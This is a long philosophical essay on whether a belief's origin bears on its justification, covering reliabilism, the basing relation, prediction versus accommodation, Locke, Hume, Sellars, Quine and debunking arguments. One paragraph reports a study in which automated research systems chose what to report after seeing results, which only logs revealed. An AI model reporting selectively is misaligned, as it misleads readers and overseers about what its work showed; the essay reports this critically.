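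Cases of forgotten evidence support Goldman's view. Suppose two people are equally sure that Lincoln was born in 1809. One read it in a good biography and the other guessed it as a child, but neither remembers where the belief came from, and nothing in their present states of mind distinguishes them. Many people would say that only the reader's belief is justified. If they are right, the difference in justification must come from how the two people formed their beliefs.

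Other cases are harder for Goldman. He imagines Jones, whose parents tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed false memories of that year. The story is untrue and Jones's memories are accurate, but he has excellent reason to trust his parents. If he goes on believing his memories, his beliefs come from a reliable process and yet don't seem justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that no other reliable process available to the person, such as taking proper account of evidence he already has, would have led him to give up the belief. The amendment is sensible, but it makes justification depend on a person's present evidence as well as on how his belief arose.

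Goldman also admitted that he couldn't say how broadly to describe a process. We could describe the process behind a single belief as seeing, seeing at dusk, or seeing a goat at dusk through a dirty window, and these may differ greatly in reliability. If the description is narrow enough to fit only one occasion, the process is either always right or always wrong. Without a way to choose the right description, it is often unclear whether a particular belief is justified under the theory.

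Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, asks what could make any degree of belief rational except that some systematically reliable process produced it. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can work through all the continuations it searches, so people who trust its moves do so because they understand how its program finds them. If only reliable causes can support a belief, it seems odd to call criticism of a belief's causes a fallacy.

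He answers that a belief's *original* cause is different from its present standing, which depends on everything now known for and against it. He says it wouldn't matter if chemists had got the idea of the benzene ring from random computer images, or from a spiritualist later exposed as a fraud. Goldman can say the same, because he counts whatever sustains a belief among its causes, as well as whatever started it. A dream may have started Kekulé's belief, but by 1865 he had the isomer counts to sustain it. Under reliabilism, then, a strange origin counts against a belief only if the belief still rests on it.

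In practice it is hard to know which beliefs still depend on their original source. Yudkowsky thinks that people change their minds less often than they suppose, and that once an idea is in their heads, they find support for it everywhere. He advises people who lose faith in a source to doubt everything they learned from it, and to be very suspicious if all of it still seems right. He doesn't advise them to believe the opposite, since a bad source can be right by accident. A reader of his essay described a friend who turned out to be a compulsive liar. The reader no longer trusted the friend but kept repeating some of the friend's claims as facts, having forgotten where they came from.

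The programmer Hal Finney suggested calling it the "genetic heuristic" when someone appeals to a belief's origin correctly, and Yudkowsky endorses the suggestion. The name fits because a heuristic is something to use until better evidence is available.

### What a belief is based on

To say whether Kekulé's belief rested on the dream or on the isomers, one needs an account of what philosophers call the basing relation, which holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, uses it to separate justified beliefs from merely justifiable ones, which a person has good reasons for but does not hold for those reasons.

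The most common view is that the reason must cause the belief, by producing or sustaining it. But causing the belief isn't always enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for believing that it hurts.

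Philosophers have tried to rule out such cases. Kevin McCain requires the reason to be a direct cause of the belief, which excludes the Sylvia case but also means that a conclusion is based only on the last step of a long argument. Ru Ye requires the person to believe that the reason supports the belief, and requires this to be part of why the reason produces the belief. This excludes the Sylvia case too, because the man with the scalded leg doesn't think that seeing Sylvia is evidence of a burn. But it may be too strict, since small children have reasons for their beliefs long before they think about what supports what.

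Keith Lehrer objected that a reason can justify a belief without causing it. He imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders and appears to have committed the first seven. The lawyer consults the cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth, and he believes them completely. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion, and he can see that the argument is correct. But the murders were so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome this wish. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know, through the argument, that his client is innocent of the eighth murder.

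Goldman found this unconvincing. If the lawyer believes his client is innocent solely because of the cards, he doesn't seem to know it or to be justified in believing it. This seems right, and it matches the judgment about Turri's juror Miss Not, who also had good evidence but didn't rely on it. But if the lawyer presents his reasoning in court, the jurors can follow each step and be justified in acquitting the client. They would have no reason to change their verdict if they later heard about the cards.

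So the cards determine whether the lawyer holds his belief justifiably, but they don't affect whether his conclusion is well supported. Goldman made a similar distinction between beliefs that are justified and claims that are suitable for a person to believe, and noted that it is close to Firth's distinction between doxastic and propositional justification. If somebody shows Nelson a proof he can follow, the theorem becomes suitable for him to believe, even if he still believes it out of confusion.

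This removes most, but not all, of the conflict between reliabilism and the separation of origin from justification. On Goldman's account, a claim is suitable for a person to believe only if a reliable process could lead her to it from her present state of mind, and that state must also have a suitable history. Someone whose premises all come from wishful thinking can't make a conclusion suitable for her to believe just by reasoning well from them. Philosophers who think that only a person's present state matters will deny this, and they and reliabilists will still disagree about the two people who have forgotten how they learned about Lincoln. Both sides can agree that once the lawyer's reasoning is in front of the jury, its strength doesn't depend on him.

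### Fitting a hypothesis to data already seen

Scientists often have to decide whether a hypothesis's history should count against it. Many people think a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for fitting one that was already known. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), Patrick Maher lists Leibniz, Huygens and Whewell among those who held this view, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who rejected it.

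The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Mill, who thought that successful predictions were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and Keynes, who called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes explained its appeal by saying that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it. If they were only guessing, he thought, the luck of having guessed first added no support for the hypothesis.

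But looking at the data first is dangerous. In 1959 Leslie Kish described a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. The study found several strong correlations, but with so many possible pairs, some were likely to appear by chance.

Suppose a researcher independently tests 20 false hypotheses at the 5% level, so each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If she had named a single false hypothesis beforehand and tested only that, the chance would have been 5%. A reader told only that a hypothesis passed at the 5% level can't tell whether she tested 20 hypotheses or just the one she had named.

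How much the missing information matters depends on what the researcher did. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and that a test is passed by a true hypothesis half of the time and by a false one 5% of the time. If the hypothesis passes one planned test, its probability rises to about 53%. But suppose the researcher tested the *same* hypothesis in 20 independent ways and reported only that it had passed. A true hypothesis would almost certainly pass at least once, but a false one would also pass at least once 64% of the time, so the report raises the probability only to about 15%.

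The case is different if she tested 20 separate hypotheses once each. If each had a 10% chance of being true, one that passed would still be 53% likely to be true, however many others she had tried. But people who test everything they can think of usually include many unlikely hypotheses, and one that starts at 1% rises only to about 9% when it passes. The other results also matter, because 20 false hypotheses would produce one pass on average. If only one of the 20 passed, she should suspect that few or none of them were true. Keynes was right to look for the difference in the other grounds for a hypothesis, but he gave too little attention to unreported failures.

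If she publishes all 20 results and explains why she chose the hypotheses, readers can do these calculations themselves, and it no longer matters when she thought of the one that passed. The harm to the evidence comes from leaving the search undisclosed. Naming a hypothesis in advance is still valuable because it lets other people check that there was no undisclosed search.

Building a hypothesis from data is sometimes harmless. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of someone who calculates the average of a class's test scores. His claim about the average comes from the same data that support it, yet it could hardly be better supported. Mayo judges a hypothesis by whether it would probably have failed if it were false. A wrong average wouldn't fit the scores, but a false claim about weaning and nail-biting could easily turn up in a large enough search.

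Maher gives an example in which timing clearly seems to matter. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, which come up in no apparent order, then recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the coin is tossed, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both now hold the same hypothesis about the 100 tosses, and the same evidence fits it. Yet the first person's prediction for the final toss has about a 50% chance of being right, while most people would bet heavily on the second's. In the notation of the test, P(H | E, O) differs from P(H | E).

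Maher's explanation is that the second person probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in a trillion trillion, so even if it is very unlikely that she can foresee the results or has rigged the coin, either is a better explanation than luck. Her case is therefore an instance of Klement's inference from a belief to a reliable process behind it. The timing of the tosses matters little. If the coin had been tossed the day before in a locked room, her list would be just as impressive, provided she had no way of seeing the results.

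A hidden search could undermine even this. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. Someone who met only that person might think she could see the future.

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the coin alternates strictly between tails and heads. It then makes little difference whether someone predicted the first 99 results or merely watched them, because anyone can see the pattern and forecast the next toss. Once the results are known, the history of the hypothesis adds little evidence for it. That history does add evidence in Maher's version, where the only sign of a pattern is that somebody managed to predict the tosses.

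The same reasoning explains why scientists may distrust a theory that its author adjusted to fit awkward facts. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some materials gained weight as they burned, some proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. In principle, anyone can see that this proposal fits badly with everything else known about substances. But the philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out that scientists aren't perfect judges of such fit, especially for their own theories, so knowing that someone built a theory to fit a result is a useful warning, though a perfect judge wouldn't need it.

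### Results whose origin is hidden

Some results come from sources that nobody else can examine. When colleagues asked the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan how he arrived at his theorems, he annoyed them by answering only that the goddess of Namakkal inspired him. Nauta (1977), in *Context of discovery en context of justification*, remarks that whether a researcher needs a goddess or a girlfriend is irrelevant to the proof.

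How a mathematician arrived at a result is irrelevant to its justification once there is a proof. Ramanujan often stated results without one, so his colleagues had to rely on other evidence, including his record. That record was remarkable but not perfect, since some of his early claims about prime numbers were false. A mathematician who didn't believe in the goddess Ramanujan credited with his formulas could still trust an unproved formula of his far more than a stranger's, just as a bank manager can rely on someone who detects forged notes by touch without knowing how she does it.

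In 2026 AI generated a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi 2026) says independent researchers reported that the code compiled within hours, which means Lean accepted the steps. No one needs to know how the AI found the steps, because Lean would have rejected an invalid step whoever wrote it.

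Celik and Al-Hashimi object that AI has sped up discovery much more than justification. They point out that a check in Lean confirms only that a conclusion follows from the formal statement and its definitions. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the statement and definitions capture the problem they meant to solve, and what the proof explains. Judging whether they capture the problem is part of justifying the result, but it is a much smaller task than checking the proof, because the statement is only a few lines long. Understanding the proof may take years, as they say, but one can have excellent reason to believe a theorem without understanding *why* it is true. In this case, the computer checked the proof in hours, so it sped up the justification too.

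Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, uses Reichenbach's distinction to argue that the inner workings of an AI system needn't be intelligible for its discoveries to be justified. In one collaboration, neural networks found patterns in the mathematics of knots that suggested conjectures, and mathematicians then proved theorems without needing to know how the networks had found the patterns. But most research doesn't end in a proof, and in those cases Mo thinks that AI systems should automatically record which experiments they ran and which data support each conclusion.

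Hidden searches show how a belief's origin can bear on its justification. Mo describes a study by Luo and colleagues of two automated research systems. One fault they found was choosing what to report after seeing the results. Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect this, and someone who read only the finished paper could easily miss it. If such a system tests 10,000 false hypotheses overnight at the 5% level, about 500 will pass. A paper about one of them can look just like a report of a single planned test unless the reader also has the log, which shows the roughly 9,500 failures.

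## How taking causes for reasons led to doubt about the external world

A fire warms a woman's skin, the change travels along her nerves to her brain, and she comes to believe that there is a fire in front of her. This explains how her belief arose, and if anything it seems to count in her favor, since a real fire started the process. But from the seventeenth century onwards, explanations like this one became the first step in an argument that nobody can know whether there are any fires:

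1. Objects outside the mind cause ideas in it.
2. The ideas are all that we directly know.
3. So we have to infer anything we believe about objects from our ideas.
4. Nobody can check such an inference against the object itself, because looking at the object only produces more ideas.
5. So we may know nothing about objects, not even whether there are any.

The argument for scepticism about the external world, which is everything outside a person's own mind, moves directly from a claim about causes to a claim about what evidence we have. Several critics think philosophers made this move only because they confused how a belief arises with what justifies it.

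### Locke's theory of ideas

John Locke supplied most of the materials for this argument, though he was not a sceptic. He used the word "idea" for anything a person has in mind when thinking. A snowball, for example, produces the ideas of white, cold and round. In Book IV of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke held that the mind is directly aware only of its own ideas, and he defined knowledge as the perception that ideas agree or disagree. We know that white isn't black because we perceive that the two ideas differ.

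In *Of the Reality of Knowledge*, a chapter of the same book, Locke raised an objection to his own view. If knowledge is only about ideas, someone who knows that a harpy isn't a centaur knows as much as someone who knows that a square isn't a circle, and a madman with a lively imagination may know more than either. So he had to explain how the mind can tell that its ideas agree with things "when it perceives nothing but its own ideas".

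Locke's answer relies on where ideas come from. He argued that the mind can't make a simple idea such as whiteness for itself, so something outside the mind must have produced it, in the regular way that God arranged to suit our needs. The idea of whiteness therefore corresponds to a power in snow to produce it, and Locke thought that was all the agreement with things the idea needed. He was less confident about ideas of substances, because people may combine simple ideas that don't occur together in nature.

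Locke had asked whether we can trust our ideas, and he answered by describing their causes. His answer also has a gap, because even if the mind can't make the idea of whiteness, something other than snow might produce it. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley soon argued that God causes such ideas directly, without material objects.

### The charge against Locke

In *Introductions to Books I and II of David Hume's Treatise* (1874), T. H. Green, an English philosopher influenced by Kant, accused Locke of a "fundamental confusion" between the question of what the simplest element of knowledge is and the question of what has to happen in a human body before a person can know anything. Green held that reality depends on thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green*, but his criticism of Locke doesn't depend on that view.

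Green traced the confusion to a metaphor. Locke compared the mind to a blank tablet on which objects make impressions. Elsewhere, Locke wrote that fire affects a human body no more than it affects a log unless the motion continues to the brain and produces a sense of heat there. Green asked what the tablet was supposed to be. It is first the sense organ, then the brain, then the mind that perceives, and finally the mind that reflects on its own perceiving, which would have to make impressions on itself. An object can literally press on a sense organ, but the word "impression" had come to be used for thought as well.

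Green granted that an educated person can think about motions in her brain, just as she can think about the earth's motion around the sun. But someone who feels warm isn't thinking about her brain just by feeling warm. He also argued that Locke's "simple" idea isn't simple, because it can be the start of knowledge only if it already includes the judgment "I have an idea which I did not make". A bare feeling includes no judgment, so it is neither true nor false, and Green thought having more such feelings wouldn't help.

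The American philosopher Richard Rorty took up this criticism in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). He argued that Locke had explained how the mind produces beliefs and mistaken this for an account of what justifies them. According to Tartaglia, Rorty thought this confusion doomed the whole project of explaining how the mind represents the world.

Rorty also tried to explain why an intelligent person would make this mistake. He suggested that Locke thought of knowledge as a relation between a person and an object, when he should have thought of it as one between a person and a proposition, such as *that the fire is hot*. If knowing the fire is a kind of contact with it, then explaining the contact explains the knowledge. But a log in the fire is also in contact with it, and the log knows nothing. A person who knows that the fire is hot must be able to tell hot from cold, and can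 be asked for a reason for thinking it is hot.

### Two senses of "impression"

Sellars gives the fullest account of how the confusion works. He called the sense datum a "mongrel" of two ideas, either of which could be called an "impression".

| | Impression as a sensation | Impression as a knowing |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | An item in the mind, such as a sensation of red | Knowing, without inference, that something is red |
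| Who can have it | Anyone with working senses, including babies and animals | Only someone who has learned to classify things |
| What philosophers wanted it for | To explain experience, including illusions | To provide evidence for everything else we know |

Sensations help explain how a person can seem to see a red triangle when there isn't one. If red triangles usually cause a certain sensation but something else occasionally causes it too, the person will have the same experience in both cases. Sellars had no objection to this hypothesis about causes.

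Philosophers wanted the other kind of impression because ordinary seeing is fallible, and nothing within an experience shows that it is accurate. They hoped to rest knowledge on something that could not be wrong, and sensations looked suitable. The phrase "a sensation of a red triangle" resembles "a thought of a celestial city", so a sensation sounds as if it is about something, as a thought is. Sensations also seem closer to the mind than any object is. Above all, it makes no sense to call a sensation, such as an itch, mistaken. Sellars replied that in that case it makes no sense to call a sensation accurate either.

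Everyday English makes it easier to mistake causes for reasons, because we say that we know people as well as facts. A philosopher can therefore say that she "knows" a red patch in the way that she knows John. But knowing the patch isn't the same as knowing *that the patch is red*, which is what a theory needs as evidence.

The sceptical argument depends on both senses of "idea". "Objects cause ideas" is plausible if ideas are sensations, but it doesn't follow that we know sensations first, or that we know them at all. If an idea is instead an instance of knowing, some ideas may well be direct, but they needn't be *about* ideas. The woman by the fire may directly know that there is a fire. Sellars added that not every believer in sense data made all these mistakes. A philosopher can argue separately that people know their sensations before anything else, but explaining perception doesn't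 show that they do.

### Hume on lasting bodies

Hume began *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), by keeping the two questions apart. He said we may well ask what causes people to believe in bodies, meaning physical objects, but that it is "in vain" to ask whether they exist, because all our reasoning takes their existence for granted.

On Locke's picture, people are aware only of their own perceptions, which stop when they shut their eyes, so it is hard to explain what causes them to believe in things that go on existing. Hume argued that the senses can't produce this belief, since they can't show anyone an object while she isn't sensing it. Reason can't produce it either, he argued, because children and peasants believe in bodies without having heard any philosophical arguments. He concluded that the belief comes from the imagination.

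Hume noticed that some perceptions are constant. His bed, table and books looked the same whenever he looked back at them. He explained the effect of this constancy in stages:

1. A person looks at a table, looks away, and looks back. The two perceptions are almost exactly alike.
2. Her mind passes from one to the other so easily that it feels like watching a single unchanging thing, and she takes them for one.
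3. She also notices the gap between them, which conflicts with their being one thing and makes her uneasy.
4. She removes the conflict by supposing that the table existed all along.
5. Her memories of many similar perceptions make this supposition vivid, and for Hume a belief simply is a vivid idea.

Philosophers notice that this can't be quite right. If you press one eye with a finger, you see everything double, and the extra images plainly don't exist on their own. Since all perceptions are of the same kind, Hume concluded that none of them do. Philosophers therefore suppose that there are both perceptions, which come and go, and objects, which last. Hume called this theory a "monstrous offspring" of reason and imagination, because it combines the conclusion, reached by reason, that perceptions are fleeting with a belief in something lasting that comes from imagination.

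By the end of his explanation of how imagination produces the belief in an external world, Hume no longer felt like trusting his senses. He could not see how "such trivial qualities of the fancy" could lead to a sound system, and he asked how we can justify believing any of it. According to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, this explanation itself reveals the grounds for doubt. Hume's only remedy was to stop thinking about the problem, and he predicted that within an hour the reader would believe in an external world again.

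Hume also had an argument that concerns justification from the start, although here he seems to move from how the belief arose to whether it is justified. We learn that one thing causes another by observing that the two regularly go together. If we observe only perceptions, we can find that one perception regularly follows another, but never that a perception regularly accompanies an object. So we can't infer objects from perceptions as we infer fire from smoke. In his later *Enquiry*, Hume wrote that justifying the philosophers' theory by argument was beyond "the power of all human capacity".

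Hume took from Locke the claim that we observe only perceptions. If Sellars is right, much of that claim's appeal comes from confusing causes with reasons, though Hume didn't confuse them in this argument.

Even if we grant the claim, Hume may have set too high a standard for inference. He described hearing a sound like a door opening while he sat in his room, and then a porter bringing him a letter from a friend two hundred leagues away. To reconcile this with his past experience, he had to suppose that the door and the stairs still existed while he couldn't see them, and that a sea and a continent lay between him and his friend. He admitted that this supposition was more convincing because no other would remove the conflict. Chemists accepted the benzene ring on similar grounds, though none of them could see a molecule. Hume objected that in making this inference we attribute more regularity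 to objects than anyone has perceived. That may weaken the inference, but it isn't worthless just because nobody can compare a perception with its object.

### Reid and Davidson on sensations

Thomas Reid thought that the word "impression" had misled Hume. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he wrote that people naturally imagine that the mind works like a body. Bodies move when other bodies strike them, so people suppose that objects make the mind perceive by striking it too. Reid accepted that objects affect the sense organs, nerves and brain, but he saw no reason to think that the mind takes an imprint like wax, or that it perceives the imprint instead of the object.

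Reid also answered one of Hume's arguments that we perceive only images. Hume had pointed out that a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it. The real table doesn't change, so he concluded that we were seeing only an image. Reid replied that a thing's apparent size depends on the angle it takes up in our view, and a real table has to take up a smaller angle from farther away. For example, a table one meter wide takes up about 28 degrees at a distance of two meters and about 6 degrees at ten. The apparent shrinking is what we should expect if we see the table itself.

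Reid's answer refutes that argument, but it doesn't show that our senses are trustworthy. He thought that belief in what we perceive comes with the perception and doesn't rest on reasoning, but this again explains how the belief arises. He had a better reply to anyone who trusts reasoning but not the senses. Both faculties, he said, "came out of the same shop", so it is arbitrary to accept one without proof and demand proof of the other.

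The American philosopher Donald Davidson also wanted to remove the go-between. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), he argued that a sensation isn't a belief or anything like one, so it can't stand in a logical relation to a belief. A sensation can cause a belief, but citing that cause doesn't show that the belief is justified. He concluded that only a belief can be a reason for holding another belief.

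The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Something can be both a cause and a reason, like the clunking noise that led the driver to decide her car needed servicing. Davidson therefore has to show that an experience has no content that could support a belief, which McDowell denies. But Davidson seems right that causing a belief is not enough to justify it.

Davidson also had an answer to the sceptic. *Davison on Skepticism* (Bueno, 2005) traces it to the claims that we must take the objects of a belief to be its causes, and that beliefs are by nature mostly true. Suppose a stranger regularly uses some word when it rains. We have little choice but to take her to be talking about rain, so her beliefs about rain can't be mostly wrong. Bueno rejects this answer. One difficulty is that if a computer had been producing all her experiences since birth, her word might refer to states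 of the computer. Most of her beliefs might then be true, but she would still have no idea what sort of world she lived in.

### Whether Locke made the mistake

Hatfield (2001), in *Epistemology and Science in the Image of Modern Philosophy*, rejects Rorty's diagnosis. He argues that Rorty overlooked or misunderstood how philosophy and science were related in Locke's time, when the new science was central to Locke's project. This matters because someone who already accepts that bodies exist can have good scientific reasons to study how they produce ideas. Locke used his account to argue about what bodies are like, not to prove that they exist. He concluded that shape and motion are in bodies much as we perceive them, while colors are not.

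Locke also stated the distinction that he supposedly missed. In Early Modern Texts' modernized version of the *Essay*, he declines to discuss which bodily changes lead to sensations, because it isn't relevant to his project. He then lists explaining where our notions come from as a separate task from measuring how certain our knowledge is and evaluating the grounds for our opinions. Locke did soon discuss the brain anyway, as Green could reply, but he can't have been simply unaware that these were different questions.

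John Yolton, another Locke scholar, went further and denied that Locke's ideas stand between us and things. On his reading, to have an idea of a fire is just to perceive the fire. This would free Locke from the sceptical argument altogether, but it is hard to reconcile with Locke's statement that the mind "knows not things immediately".

Locke's argument from the causes of simple ideas is better than Rorty suggests. Locke trusted these ideas because he thought God had arranged for things to produce ideas that suit our needs, not merely because something caused them. That premise connects how a belief arose with whether it is justified. Reliabilists argue in a similar way, usually without God. Any such argument needs support for its connecting premise. Locke thought he could prove God's existence from his own without assuming that bodies exist, so his argument isn't obviously circular, but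 few philosophers now accept the proof. The charge of confusion therefore fits his claim that we immediately know only our ideas better than it fits his reasons for trusting them.

### Scepticism without ideas

Rorty did not claim that every form of scepticism comes from Locke's mistake. He separated doubts about what lies behind our ideas from the much older problem of the criterion. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of around 200 AD, pointed out that people who disagree about what is true need a criterion to settle the matter. If they also disagree about the criterion, they need a way to show that theirs is right. Any defense of it is circular or ends in dogma or an endless regress, the last two of which also appear in the problem that Popper found in Fries. The problem of the criterion doesn't involve ideas or causes, and it applies to beliefs about arithmetic as much as to beliefs about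 tables.

The dream argument is harder for Rorty to set aside because it specifically concerns the external world. In its best-known version, from his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes remembers having dreamed that he was sitting by the fire when he was really in bed. One can put the argument like this:

1. To know that there is a fire in front of her, a person must know that she isn't dreaming it.
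2. Any test she uses to find out might be part of the dream.
3. So she doesn't know that there is a fire in front of her.

The argument would work even if she sees fires directly when awake, rather than perceiving only ideas, as long as she can't tell that she is awake. Locke answered that being in a fire feels very different from dreaming of being in one, and that if everything is a dream, arguments are useless. But people sometimes find a dream convincing while they are in it, and the uselessness of arguments wouldn't show that she is awake.

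Better answers to the sceptic deny that a person has to rule out dreaming before she can know anything. Sellars observed that since empirical knowledge does rest on kinds of observation that are sometimes mistaken, most people would conclude that knowledge doesn't need an infallible basis. McDowell argues that someone who actually sees a fire has a better reason to believe in it than someone who only seems to see one, even if she couldn't tell the difference from the inside. Both may be right, but they disagree with the sceptic about what it takes to have a good reason, and neither accuses the sceptic of taking causes for reasons.

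A sceptic can even use causes legitimately. If a real world and a lifelong dream would produce exactly the same experiences, those experiences can't favor one over the other, so someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the real world should keep them. But furniture rarely stays in the same place for years in ordinary dreams, so the constancy and coherence that Hume described are strong evidence that we aren't in one. To avoid this evidence, the sceptic has to propose a dream as orderly as a real world would be. We can then ask why anyone should have thought such a dream likely before considering the evidence, but pointing out Locke's mistake doesn't answer that question.

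So Rorty's diagnosis removes an important argument for scepticism, perhaps the most influential in modern philosophy, but it doesn't show that all scepticism rests on a confusion.

### Replacing epistemology with psychology

In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that attempts to derive our knowledge of bodies from sensations had got no further than Hume. Carnap had tried to translate statements about bodies into statements about experience. Quine thought this was hopeless, because a single statement about a body usually predicts particular experiences only in combination with many other beliefs.

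Since nobody could rebuild knowledge from sensations, Quine proposed to study how people actually get from sensory stimulation to theories of the world. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asked. Using science to justify science from the outside would be circular, but he had given up on that kind of justification. He later pointed out that sceptics rely on science too, since we recognize illusions by comparing them with how bodies really are. He didn't object to this, because one may assume a theory in order to refute it.

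Quine's proposal could leave out the question of whether our beliefs are justified. Psychologists can explain how people learn from evidence, but they can also explain how a misleading word list makes students certain of a wrong anagram. Calling only the first a good way to form beliefs requires a standard. Quine later said there is one, and compared its rules to engineering because they tell us which methods help us find the truth. This answer is sensible, but it brings back the difference between describing a method and recommending it.

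Quine also kept some of Locke's vocabulary. In 1969 he called the stimulation of a person's sensory receptors all the evidence she has to go on. Davidson and Rorty objected to calling it evidence. The stimulation helps cause her beliefs, but she has usually never thought about it, so she can hardly offer it as a reason.

In *Justification, Discovery and the Naturalizing of Epistemology* (1980), Harvey Siegel defended Reichenbach's distinction between the contexts of discovery and justification. He argued that merging epistemology with psychology is an indirect but equally serious attack on the distinction, and that it fails. He thought we still need the distinction to understand how scientific claims can purport to portray nature correctly. Psychology gives a good reason to agree with him. When Nisbett and Wilson reported that the position of the stockings had influenced shoppers, Newell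 and Shanks asked whether the data supported that conclusion. A psychological study of how Nisbett and Wilson came to believe it would not have answered that question.

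## Arguments that discredit a belief by explaining it

People often explain a belief in order to discredit it. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would lose her seat otherwise. Her opponents may point this out, but her motive doesn't show that her position is wrong, just as losing money and votes over it wouldn't show that it was right.

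A debunking argument is a more careful attempt to discredit a belief in this way. It aims to show that the belief is unjustified because its causes have no connection with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its basic form:

1. **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why a person believes p.
2. **Epistemic premise:** that process does not track the truth about p.
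3. So her belief that p is unjustified.

Kahane calls such a process "off track". Tossing a coin is one example, but most are less random. A doting mother may admire her son for what he does, but she would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite.

People confuse origin with justification when they conclude that a belief is unjustified from the causal premise alone. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease, hidradenitis suppurativa, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the diagnosis is right, a critic still has to find fault with the reasons Marx gave for his views. Every belief has causes, as James told the medical materialists, so if the causal premise were enough, a critic could discredit any belief.

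The causal premise also has to be stronger than it looks. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. His limited musical talent is part of the explanation of his belief, but nobody thinks worse of relativity because of it. A debunker has to show that the off-track process ruled out one that would track the truth. If Marx's illness only drew his attention to alienation, and good evidence then convinced him, the argument fails. It may still succeed if he merely had reasons to give, because the illness might also have made him accept bad ones.

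Even a successful debunking argument shows only that someone's belief is unjustified. Kahane adds that discrediting the belief in p does not justify believing the opposite, which may have a debunking explanation too. The person might also find better grounds for p. But Kahane thinks that reasons eventually run out, especially in ethics. It is hard to see what could support the belief that pain is bad in itself, apart from the intuition that it is, so a debunker who discredits that intuition may leave the belief without any support.

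### A pill and a university

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines two pills. One makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and the other makes them believe that he won. According to *On a Certain Kind of Philosophical Error* (2009), a blog post that criticizes the example, Joyce claims that someone who learns she took the first pill should doubt whether Napoleon lost.

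Most people have also read about Waterloo in history books, so the example works best for someone whose belief rests on the pill alone. She should suspend judgment until she has looked up the battle.

Whether the epistemic premise is true depends on how people get the pills. If someone mixes equal numbers of pills that produce true beliefs and pills that produce false ones in a bowl, and people take one at random, half of them will end up with a false belief. But suppose a history teacher gives her pupils only pills that produce true beliefs. The pills work the same way, yet a pupil who learns of this policy has an excellent reason to keep the belief. So even a complete account of how the pill affects the brain wouldn't show whether the process tracks the truth.

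The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a real example in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. He noticed that most people of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford, as he had, accepted it, while most who had studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, rejected it. Cohen could have gone to Harvard. He concluded that, in a sense, he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this bothered him because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

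An Oxford education differs from a pill that produces a belief because Oxford's teachers gave arguments. If those arguments were good, Cohen's education tracked the truth in this case. But Harvard's teachers gave arguments too. Suppose the two universities produced equal numbers of philosophers, all of whom agreed with their teachers. Whichever side is right, half of these philosophers found a mistaken view convincing after excellent training. Cohen should therefore be less confident, but he has no reason to switch sides, since he would have had the same worry if he had gone to Harvard.

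Most of this reason for doubt comes from the disagreement. Cohen would have had a similar worry if he had known only that equally able philosophers had studied the question and rejected the distinction. His biography also shows that he can't take much comfort from the agreement of his Oxford contemporaries, because it has a common cause. He can go back to the arguments, as Joyce's pill-taker can go to a library. That is worth doing, but it will help him less than the library helps the pill-taker, because he will judge the arguments with habits of mind that he partly learned at Oxford.

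### Whether every cause undermines a belief

In *Miracles* (1947), the English writer C. S. Lewis used an argument of this kind against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is:

1. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the thought that naturalism is true.

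Lewis thought everyone already accepts the first step in daily life. We take a sober man seriously if he says the house is full of snakes, but we don't bother to look if we know he has delirium tremens, the confusion and hallucinations that can follow when a heavy drinker stops drinking.

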